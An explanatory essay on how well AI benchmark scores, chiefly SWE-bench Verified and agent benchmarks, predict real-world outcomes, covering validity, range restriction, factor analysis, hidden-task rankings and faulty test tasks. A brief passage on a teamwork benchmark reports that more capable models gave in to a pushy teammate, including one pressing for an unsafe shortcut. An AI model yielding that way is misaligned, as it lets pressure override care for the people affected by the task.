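# Do AI benchmark scores predict real-world deployment outcomes?

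## What a benchmark score is and what it could predict

People compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of grading the answers. Companies publish their language models' scores on benchmarks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other subjects, and public leaderboards rank the models by these scores. Most of the tasks already have known answers, so nobody needs them done for their own sake. A score matters as a guide to whether people can use what the system produces in real work, and whether they get more done with it than without it.

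Benchmark scores inform many decisions. Leaderboard rankings influence what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise, according to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a statistical study of one leaderboard. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, considers accurate measurement of its models important for its decisions about release and safety. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes such tests as a way to track and forecast how well models can act on their own. The European Union's AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", according to *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), the web summary of a large review of benchmarks.

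### How a score is made

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, is a convenient example because its makers documented each step of building it. It is a subset of *SWE-bench*, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss their code. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the ones that a maintainer had merged, that resolved a reported problem, or "issue", and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each change, and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of these for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and released 500 of those that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

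One of the 500 tasks comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because the code referred to a variable before giving it a value. The system under test receives that report and a copy of the code from before the repair. It has to find the cause in a project that may contain thousands of files and write a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. A grading program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the system cannot see. Tests in the first group failed before the human repair and passed after it. In this case, they check that kernS now returns the right expression. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the repair, and they check that the patch has not broken existing features. The patch succeeds only if every test in both groups passes. The score is the percentage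 of tasks with a successful patch, so 80% means 400 out of 500.

A model attempts SWE-bench tasks through a harness, the software around it that provides tools, memory and instructions. The choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI compared published results for GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of them with an early harness that looked up files for the model, and 28.3% with a later harness called CodeR. A leaderboard entry is therefore a score for a model and a harness together. SWE-bench keeps a separate "Bash Only" leaderboard for people who want to compare the models themselves. Scores under the same benchmark name can also come from different set-ups. Epoch AI, a research group, runs the benchmark independently. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page covers the 484 tasks that the group has validated on its own machines, and the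 group substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026. A firm that builds its own harness around a model creates another combination, probably one that nobody has scored.

The average score also reflects a choice to count every task the same. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take an experienced developer less than 15 minutes, and that only 45 would take more than an hour. A system could fail all 45 long tasks and still score 91%. The tasks are also unevenly spread across projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 of the 2,294 original tasks (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). A company whose programmers mostly do long jobs in other languages would want to weight the tasks quite differently.

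Benchmark scores are also subject to sampling error. If the 500 tasks were a random draw from all tasks of their kind, a score of 80% would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500)), so a lead of a point or two over another model may well be luck. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

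The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then stopped reporting the benchmark, citing faulty tests and contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers.

### Measuring an ability and forecasting a result

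Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts a later outcome. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) defines predictive validity as the correlation between test scores and an outcome, such as success in medical school.

People who doubt the construct validity of SWE-bench Verified question whether a pass reflects skill at repairing software or memory of some very well-known projects. Predictive validity is about later outcomes, such as whether firms that switch to the higher-scoring model end up merging more of its code.

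A benchmark can measure an ability well but predict outcomes poorly, or the reverse. A flawless test of mental arithmetic would do little to predict which nurses will be good with patients. A number can also predict results without measuring any ability. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models predict the effects of changes at companies, compared several ways of guessing which of two models would do better on real changes. Guessing from price per output token, which isn't a measure of business judgement, was right for 67% of pairs, compared with about half for coin-flipping.

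Psychologists now treat successful prediction as one of several kinds of evidence that a test measures what it should, a view that *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) traces to Samuel Messick. The paper also distinguishes predictive validity, where the outcome comes after the test, from concurrent validity, where researchers collect both at about the same time. The time gap probably matters less for a language model than for a student, since a released model does not keep learning between the test and deployment, although its harness and users do change.

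There is little evidence of either kind. Just over half (53.4%) of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity, including those whose makers only argued that their design captured what users want. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% compared results with a more realistic setting. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, reports that new tests are usually checked by comparing them with established ones, but hardly any established AI benchmark has itself passed such a check.

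### Ranking, level and gain

The claim that a benchmark predicts performance in use can mean three things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for the others.

- Ranking: if one system outscores another, does it also do better in use?
- Level: if a system scores 80%, does about 80% of its work succeed in use?
- Gain: if a new version scores ten points higher, how much does the outcome improve?

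Suppose a firm tries four coding systems on its own backlog and counts the patches that its reviewers accept. The numbers are invented.

| System | Benchmark score | Patches the firm accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 30% |
| B | 61% | 31% |
| C | 74% | 32% |
| D | 83% | 33% |

The ranking is perfect, since the rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two orderings agree, is exactly 1. The ordinary correlation is above 0.99. But the level is badly off. A manager who read D's score as a success rate would expect 83 good patches in a hundred and get 33. The gain is also tiny, with each extra point of score going with about a tenth of a point of acceptance. A correlation cannot reveal either problem, because halving all the outcomes or squeezing them into a narrow band leaves it unchanged.

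Scores can also predict the level of performance well but the order badly. If three systems score 60%, 61% and 62%, and the firm accepts 62%, 61% and 60% of their patches, respectively, each score is within two points of the acceptance rate but the ranking is reversed. The firm would lose very little by choosing the system with the highest score, because its acceptance rate is only two points below the best.

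Which of these matters depends on the decision. A buyer who has decided to buy one of two systems needs only the ranking. A hospital deciding whether to use any system at all needs the level, as does a regulator setting a pass mark. Anyone who pays extra for an upgrade, or forecasts the effects of next year's models from a trend in scores, relies on the gain.

A contest for AI agents (models that carry out many steps with tools) that handle industrial maintenance, which drew 149 teams, showed a mild version of the mismatch. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the planning part, with 20 teams, ranks on the public leaderboard correlated at 0.69 with ranks on a hidden set of tasks, but the average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. The public leaderboard therefore partly predicted how teams would rank on the hidden tasks but overstated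 how well they would score. The hidden tasks were also test tasks, so the contest did not measure performance in a working factory.

Gain is the hardest of the three to establish because it is a causal claim. Over a couple of years, scores go up, harnesses improve and people learn to use the tools, so output may rise for any of these reasons. A developer can also raise a score by training on tasks that resemble the benchmark, without any change that users would notice. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people a stronger or weaker model and hold everything else fixed.

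### From an accepted answer to the economy

"Outcome" also needs a definition. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) imagine a company deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports an 89% pass rate on a benchmark and 32% faster work on tickets. The pass rate describes the model's output, but Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that the company wants to know how much the assistant changes what its engineers can achieve, including what they can still do later without it.

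Between a passed test and a richer company lie several steps, and different kinds of study measure at different ones.

| Outcome | What researchers count | Kind of study |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answer | Merged code, work that an expert would use | Expert review of test answers; records of pull requests |
| Worker's output | Time per task, quality, patients correctly treated | Randomised trials; experiments with stronger and weaker models; developers' records |
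| Firm's output | Products shipped, sales, profit | Company records; trials of agents that run a business |
| The economy | Output per hour, employment, prices | National statistics |

Statistical studies of score tables compare benchmark scores with other scores, not with deployment outcomes. Zhu, for instance, tests whether other benchmarks predict scores on tests of paid professional work, but does not study actual economic effects. For safety tests, the outcome to predict is how often a deployed model does something harmful.

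An effect can shrink at each step from task to worker to firm to national economy. Suppose writing code fills 30% of a developer's week, and a tool halves the time it takes. That frees 15% of the week, so the developer can do at most about 18% more work (1 / 0.85), however high the tool's benchmark score. If the firm's testers already had more code than they could check, the firm ships nothing extra. And if an entire industry that makes 5% of a country's output produced 10% more, national output would rise by about 0.5%. A lack of visible change in national statistics is therefore weak evidence against a large effect on individual workers.

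A benchmark's acceptance rate can also understate how much a model helps a worker. The benchmark counts a patch that fails one test out of a hundred as a failure, but a developer can finish that patch and may save most of an afternoon.

### Why a good test can look useless among similar systems

The correlation between score and outcome also depends on which systems a study compares. It falls when researchers compare only systems of similar strength, even if the test stays the same. Statisticians call this range restriction. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* illustrates it with people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. The two scores correlate at 0.66 across the whole group, but at only 0.43 among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT.

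The size of the fall follows from a short formula:

r' = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

In this formula, r is the correlation across all systems, and u is the spread (standard deviation) of scores among the systems being compared, divided by the spread among all systems. The result, r', is the correlation to expect in the narrower group. Admissions researchers mostly use the formula in the other direction, to estimate r from r', and call this Thorndike's correction. Revelle notes in *Correct correlations for restriction of range* that the formula works both ways.

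To derive the formula, we scale scores and outcomes so that both have a variance of 1 across all systems. A straight line fitted to the points then has slope r, and the scatter around it has variance 1 − r². If we keep only a group of systems whose scores have standard deviation u, the line and the scatter stay the same, so outcomes within the group have variance r²u² + 1 − r². The correlation within the group is the slope times the standard deviation of the scores, divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) points out that the formula assumes a straight-line relation and equally wide scatter everywhere. For the SAT example, u is 0.51 and the formula gives 0.41, close to the 0.43 in the data.

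For AI systems, the correlation can fall much more steeply. Suppose a coding benchmark correlates at 0.8 with the share of patches that firms accept, across everything from small old models to the newest, and the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. A buyer considers only the leading models, whose scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, so u = 0.3. The correlation among those models is then (0.8 × 0.3) / √(0.36 + 0.0576), or about 0.37. The score accounts for only 14% of the variation in outcomes among them, compared with 64% across all models. With ten leading models, a 95% confidence interval around 0.37 would run from roughly -0.3 to 0.8, so even a well-designed study of a good benchmark could easily fail to detect the correlation.

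A low correlation within a selected group does not prove that a test is worthless. Zimmermann and colleagues recount that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it orders the students who got in. The 0.8 is the relevant figure for whether the benchmark tracks anything real. But the 0.37 should not simply be dismissed as an error, because it is the relevant figure for a buyer choosing among the leading models. A study that mixes weak old models with strong new ones will make the benchmark look more useful for that choice than it is.

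*RehearsalBench* ranked 12 models on its benchmark and on real company changes, and the two rankings correlated at 0.92. Still, one model came second on the benchmark and fifth on the real changes, where the models in fourth to eighth place scored so close together that small differences changed their order.

In the formula, range restriction can pull a correlation towards zero but can't make it negative, because u is always positive. *BenchScope* (2026) compared scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, with scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning through stories. The correlation was about +0.5 across a wide range of model sizes, but about -0.68 among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Something else must explain the negative correlation, perhaps that developers had trained some of those models specially for mathematics. A buyer who picked among them by MATH score would have tended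 to get a model that did worse on MuSR.

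## Do scores predict other scores and unseen tasks?

The negative correlation between MATH and MuSR is unusual. Across a wide range of models, those that score higher on one benchmark nearly always score higher on the others. The benchmarks may measure a broad ability that would also show in real work. But the scores may also correlate partly because the benchmarks share a format and grading style that real work lacks.

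### One ability or several

Researchers study this agreement using a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Zhu took such a table on 6 July 2026 from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests all the models itself with the same harness. After removing models and benchmarks with too few scores, Zhu had 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort, so a model can appear several times. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (jobs on a computer's command line), τ²-Bench (tasks with tools and a simulated user) and τ³-Banking (bank procedures). The other eight cover science questions, research coding, long documents and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, and the main results are based on those.

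Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another.

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would produce such correlations. It treats each standardised score as a weighted sum of the factors plus a part that is unique to the benchmark:

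score on benchmark j = λⱼ₁f₁ + λⱼ₂f₂ + … + εⱼ

Here f₁ and f₂ are a model's standing on each factor, and εⱼ is the unique part. The weights λ, called loadings, measure how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. If there were only one factor, with a loading of 0.9 on every benchmark, every pair of benchmarks would correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An average correlation of 0.79 is therefore about what one strong factor would produce.

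To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu mainly used parallel analysis, which compares the real table with tables of random numbers. The comparison uses eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent dimension of the table, counting each benchmark's variation as 1. Zhu's largest eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12, and the second was 0.91. In random tables of the same size, the 95th percentiles were 1.79 for the largest and 1.57 for the second. Only the largest real eigenvalue exceeded its corresponding 95th percentile, so Zhu kept one factor.

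Other rules for choosing the number of factors give different answers. Zhu notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models in 2023, and Maimon and colleagues found eight among 60 models in 2026. Even on Zhu's own table, another common criterion selected four.

Before the analysis, Zhu decided that a separate factor for the economic benchmarks, after an adjustment for release date, would count as evidence that they measure something distinct. No such factor appeared. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But a set of hard terminal tasks that Zhu had classed as scientific coding also loaded on it at 0.82, and a general-knowledge test that penalises wrong guesses loaded at 0.69. The factor is therefore hard to interpret as economic value in particular.

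### The role of release date

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which alone can make two tests look related. Similarly, running speed and reading ability would correlate strongly among children aged 6 to 16, because older children do better at both. In Zhu's table, release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on the main factor (R² = 0.505).

Zhu then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and repeated the factor analysis on the variation the lines left unexplained. In the three-factor version, the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set beforehand. The 95% interval for the drop runs from -5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop. With one row per model instead of one per setting,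 the drop was 24.1 points.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying Construct Validity in Large Language Model Evaluations*, had made a similar adjustment on another table, the Open LLM Leaderboard, but for model size instead of release date. According to Zhu, one factor explained 72% of the variation the tests there shared, and it tracked the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When Kearns removed the part of each score predicted by a scaling law, a formula linking size to performance, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu used release dates because companies mostly do not publish the sizes of their leading models.

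Part of what these adjustments remove is real progress. A firm that replaces a two-year-old system with a new one will benefit from whatever improved in between. But the trend doesn't help a buyer choose between two models released in the same month, so the adjusted correlations are more relevant to that buyer.

### Predicting one benchmark from the rest

Zhu also tested prediction more directly by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. Release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variation in the hidden scores. A single index, the plain average of the other benchmarks, explained 77%, and three factors explained 81%.

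Compared with the single index, which is a simple average, the three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The scores had a variance of 1 and the single index left an error of about 0.22, so the factors removed roughly a sixth of the remaining error, a modest improvement.

Several factors predict the economic benchmarks better than one index does, even though those benchmarks have no factor of their own. Both findings can hold because, with only 96 rows, a second factor must be large to stand out from random numbers, but a small one can still improve a forecast. Using several factors also improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks, by an average of 0.048, so the table as a whole contains more structure than one number can represent.

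The result holds for two linear forecasting methods, ridge regression and elastic net, but not for the two methods Zhu tried that are built from decision trees, which sort models into groups using cut-off values. With the tree methods, the three factors gave a larger error than the single index, by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for gradient boosting. The tree methods were also less accurate than the linear ones when both used the single index, which is a reason to give the linear result more weight, but Zhu had not committed to a method in advance. The test was also fairly easy, because whenever Zhu hid one of the four economic benchmarks, the other three remained among the predictors. Zhu did not try hiding all four together.

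Forecasts that are accurate on average can still be far off for individual models. On GDPval, Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations above its forecast, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick fell furthest below theirs.

A general index also captures some abilities poorly. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 18 models on 240 tasks in which a teammate causes a problem, for instance by pressing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a fact. To separate teamwork from general skill, they scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone. Teamwork scores still differed by up to 11 points out of 100 between models with nearly the same general capability. In tasks about handling conflict, more capable models tended to do worse because they gave in to a pushy teammate. The best conflict score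 at default settings, 53%, came from Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was second from last overall.

Agreement between agent benchmarks also varies a lot. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues cite an analysis by Bandel and colleagues (2026) in which rank correlations between six varied agent benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

### Rankings on hidden tasks

A stricter check is to rank systems on public tasks and then on tasks the systems' developers have never seen. Two such checks from 2026 gave very different results.

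*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares teams' ranks on public and hidden tasks in the AssetOpsBench contest for industrial maintenance agents. The ranks correlated at 0.69 for planning but at -0.13 for execution, where teams improved the way agents carried out a fixed plan. The public leader fell from 72.73% to 45.45% on the hidden tasks, while two teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64%.

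The other is the teamwork benchmark, for which Wu and colleagues published 160 tasks and kept 80 private. They compared how the two sets ranked 24 entries (the 18 models, plus six of them again at high reasoning effort). The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs of entries came in the same order on both sets. The contest used Spearman's correlation, which usually gives a higher number for the same agreement, so the gap between the two studies is probably larger than it looks.

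| | Contest: planning | Contest: execution | Agents as teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 | 24 |
| Public tasks | 11 | 11 | 160 |
| Hidden tasks | 11 | 11 | 80 |
| Models | One for all teams | One for all teams | 18 |
| Rank agreement | 0.69 (Spearman) | -0.13 (Spearman) | 0.88 (Kendall) |
| Average score | 54.0% public, 42.7% hidden | 54.6% public, 53.2% hidden | 2.7 points apart |

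Sample size probably explains much of the difference. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues give a 95% interval of about -0.64 to 0.45 for the execution result and describe that result as only suggestive. The contest retrospective's conclusion that public execution scores "carry no signal" about hidden performance is too strong, because 13 entries cannot rule out a moderate positive correlation.

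The small number of tasks also makes the scores noisy. With 11 tasks and a typical score near 55%, the standard error of one team's score is about 15 points (√(0.55 × 0.45 / 11)). If the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, public and hidden scores would correlate at only about 0.3 (100 / (100 + 225)), even if both sets tested exactly the same ability. The 13 execution entries had only five distinct public scores, so solving one more task could move a team several places.

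Range restriction would also lower the contest's correlations, because every team had to use the same model, Llama 3 70B, and could edit only a limited part of the code. Wu and colleagues compared systems whose overall scores ran from 19 to 82, but their public and private rankings agree less among the top models. On the public tasks, the top four models at default settings were Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in that order. The same four led on the private tasks, but the order was Astra, Opus, Argon, Sol. Three of the six pairs reversed, so Kendall's tau for these four is zero. The differences are well within the margins of error. So the benchmark separates strong teammates from weak ones on new tasks, but would not help much in choosing among the best four.

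Tuning to the public leaderboard is a third possible cause. Each contest team could submit up to 50 times, and the organisers ran its best public entry on the hidden tasks. The best of many attempts is usually a lucky one, so its score tends to fall on a second test. This may account for part of the 11.3-point drop in planning, although the hidden tasks also involved unfamiliar types of equipment and may have been harder. Tuning explains the execution result less well, because the average execution score hardly fell. In the teamwork study, developers could not tune their models to the public tasks before the comparison, although many of the tasks adapt older benchmarks. The agreement of 0.88 could fall once developers compete on the public set.

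### Rankings that last longer than levels

The idea that rankings carry over to new tests comes partly from image recognition. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the field's central benchmark in the 2010s. In 2019, Recht and colleagues gathered new test photographs by following the original procedure and re-tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. (*Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites this re-test as a case of falling ranks, but the main change was in the level.)

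*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, gives further examples. Model rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, largely matched those on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy web dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

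Hardt does not think this stability extends to today's language models. In the ImageNot experiment, every design learned from the same data. Language models learn from different, mostly undisclosed text, so a weaker model may have trained more on the kind of task being tested. One remedy is to give each model the same extra training on the task before testing it. This allows a fairer comparison of the underlying models, but a buyer who will use a model as sold may care more about how it performs without that training.

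Another problem is that when a leaderboard combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change which model leads. Hardt compares this to the paradoxes of voting. Suppose that model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and that a leaderboard orders models by average rank. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two weak models that rank below both on the first two tasks, but between B and A on the third. A drops from second to fourth on that task, so its average becomes 2, and B takes the lead with 1.67 even though neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview, describes Hardt as now believing that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but can be fixed.

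Evidence on agents is more encouraging about rankings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used results from eight benchmarks to test whether a subset of tasks could stand in for a full test. It predicted full scores for agents that were not used to choose the tasks, including agents with unfamiliar harnesses and agents released later. With the best way of choosing tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, but the R² for the scores themselves fell from 0.90 in the easiest setting to 0.54 in the hardest. On one web-browsing benchmark, the rank correlation for unfamiliar harnesses stayed above 0.90, but R² was negative, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average score for every agent.

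Predicting scores from fewer tasks saves money. Ndzomga recommends running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, since tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to distinguish them. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. But the full test includes the subset, so some of the agreement between their rankings is built in. High agreement does not mean that the ranking would hold on a different benchmark, let alone in deployment.

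It also matters what is being ranked. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much of the variation in standing on nine agent benchmarks reflects lasting differences. A reliability of 1 would mean all of it. For complete systems, each a model with its harness, reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. For models regardless of harness, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Their formula for models shows why:

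reliability = M / (M + T/n + H/h + E/(n·h))

M is the variance of lasting differences between models. T measures how much models' relative standing changes from task to task, H measures how much it changes from harness to harness, and E covers the remaining variation. The test has n tasks and h harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks the terms with T and E but does not change H/h. For Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, even infinitely many tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough, since most of the benchmarks had results from only two harnesses.

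This is compatible with Ndzomga's findings. Ndzomga ranked complete agents using their own results on some of the tasks, while Hardy and colleagues asked whether the models would keep their order in a different harness. A firm can trust the ranking much more if it buys the system the leaderboard tested than if it plans to build its own harness around the model.

Hardy and colleagues also compared their results with model rankings on four agent benchmarks they had left out of the analysis. Simple average scores on the nine original benchmarks agreed only moderately with these rankings, with a mean Kendall's tau of 0.46, which means about 73% of model pairs were in the same order. Estimating each model's ability while adjusting for differences in tasks, harnesses and benchmarks raised the mean tau to 0.79, or about 89% of pairs. In the largest comparison, which covered 20 models on SWE-bench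 Verified, tau rose from 0.57 to 0.77. The other three comparisons had only six or seven models each.

Estimates of AI progress can be unreliable even when the ranking of models is stable. Zhu describes a price index for AI services that uses benchmark scores to adjust for quality. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

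### Forecasting success on a single task

ADeLe, a method published in *Nature* in April 2026, is meant to predict whether a particular model will manage a particular task, which a firm cannot learn from a ranking. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), ADeLe scores each task on 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. Each score is the amount of that ability the task demands. Researchers then run a model on many scored tasks and build an ability profile from where it succeeds and fails. To forecast its result on a new task, they compare the task's demands with the profile.

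Suppose a model usually handles reasoning demands up to level 4 but attention demands only up to level 2 (the levels are invented). The method would predict that the model solves a short, difficult logic puzzle but fails to find every inconsistent date in a long contract. An average score over both kinds of task would not show this difference.

Factor analysis can describe a benchmark only after models have been tested on it, because the factors come from the scores. A profile can be compared with any task whose demands someone can rate. In principle, a firm could rate the jobs in its own backlog and forecast which ones to hand to a model before running the model on any of them.

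Using the profiles, the researchers also found that many existing benchmarks measure abilities other than the ones they are supposed to measure. They think this explains some of the dispute over whether AI can reason, because tests labelled "reasoning" range from basic problem-solving to advanced logic that needs expert knowledge.

Cambridge Judge Business School describes the forecasts as accurate but gives no figure. An accuracy figure would also need a baseline, because if a model solves 85% of the tasks in a set, a forecaster who always predicts success will be right 85% of the time. The forecasts are useful to the extent that they beat this baseline, particularly on tasks from outside the benchmarks that produced the profile.

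### When the outcome is another test

In all of these studies, the outcome is performance on another test. The benchmarks in Zhu's table also share a harness and an operator, so they may rank models similarly partly because some models suit that set-up better than others. Hidden tasks guard against memorised answers and tuning, but they use the same grader and the same kind of instructions.

Strong correlations between tests place surprisingly weak limits on how well a test predicts anything else. Suppose benchmark A correlates at 0.79 with benchmark B, and B correlates at 0.6 with the share of work that a firm accepts. It is tempting to assume that A must predict acceptance reasonably well too. But if a is the correlation between A and B, and b is the correlation between B and acceptance, the correlation between A and acceptance can lie anywhere in this range:

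ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With these numbers, the correlation between Benchmark A and accepted work could be anywhere from about -0.02 to 0.96. Benchmark A could predict accepted work very well or not at all, and we would need data on accepted work to find out which.

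## What the test tasks cover and where they are faulty

A benchmark can be a poor guide to whether a model's work will be accepted if its tasks differ from the work people need done, or if its grader fails good answers and passes bad ones. Researchers who have reviewed benchmarks task by task have found many cases of both problems.

### Where the tasks come from

Bean and colleagues recorded how the makers of 445 benchmarks had obtained their tasks, and also found evidence of construct validity for only about half of those benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, discarded irrelevant ones using keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts read the rest.

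Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their tasks at random from a defined set. At least 27% relied partly on whatever data was easy to get, and 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks. Tasks chosen for convenience may share a quirk that real work lacks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A score on them would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Adding more AIME problems would not fix this, and the usual standard error does not account for it because it assumes a random draw.

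Answer formats can also cause errors. Of the benchmarks, 21.1% asked for answers in a structured format such as JSON, which a model can get wrong even after solving the problem.

These percentages are somewhat rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out everything after 2024 and benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so its figures may not apply to newer tests built from paid work.

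### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Three developers had screened each task in SWE-bench Verified, but many faults remained. Before dropping the benchmark in February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, a user of Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, asks for its diagrams to take account of type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the request doesn't mention, so a patch that works but names the function differently fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One SymPy task describes a single bug,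 but the tests cover three because the human programmer had fixed three at once.

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 did not reliably solve. It represents 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. If nobody could pass those 82 fairly and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%. The audit probably missed many tasks with the opposite fault, tests weak enough to accept a bad patch, because models tend to pass those tasks. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its SWE-bench page.

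OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Its tasks are longer and more realistic, and leading models' scores on the 731 public ones rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

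The faults fall into four groups, which affect scores differently.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct patches fail because they differ in some detail from the original repair | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | Tests enforce requirements that nobody could reasonably infer | Too low |
| Misleading prompt | The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low |
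| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete patches pass | Too high |

Low coverage was the engineers' most common choice of main problem for only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, so most of the broken tasks should make scores too low. That is hard to reconcile with the best model's score of 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers found no fault in 482 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Low coverage can explain only about 69 of those. In the other 36 or more, the model passed tests that should have rejected a normal correct solution. Some of these tasks may have been unfair without being impossible, and the model may have guessed well or remembered the original repair.

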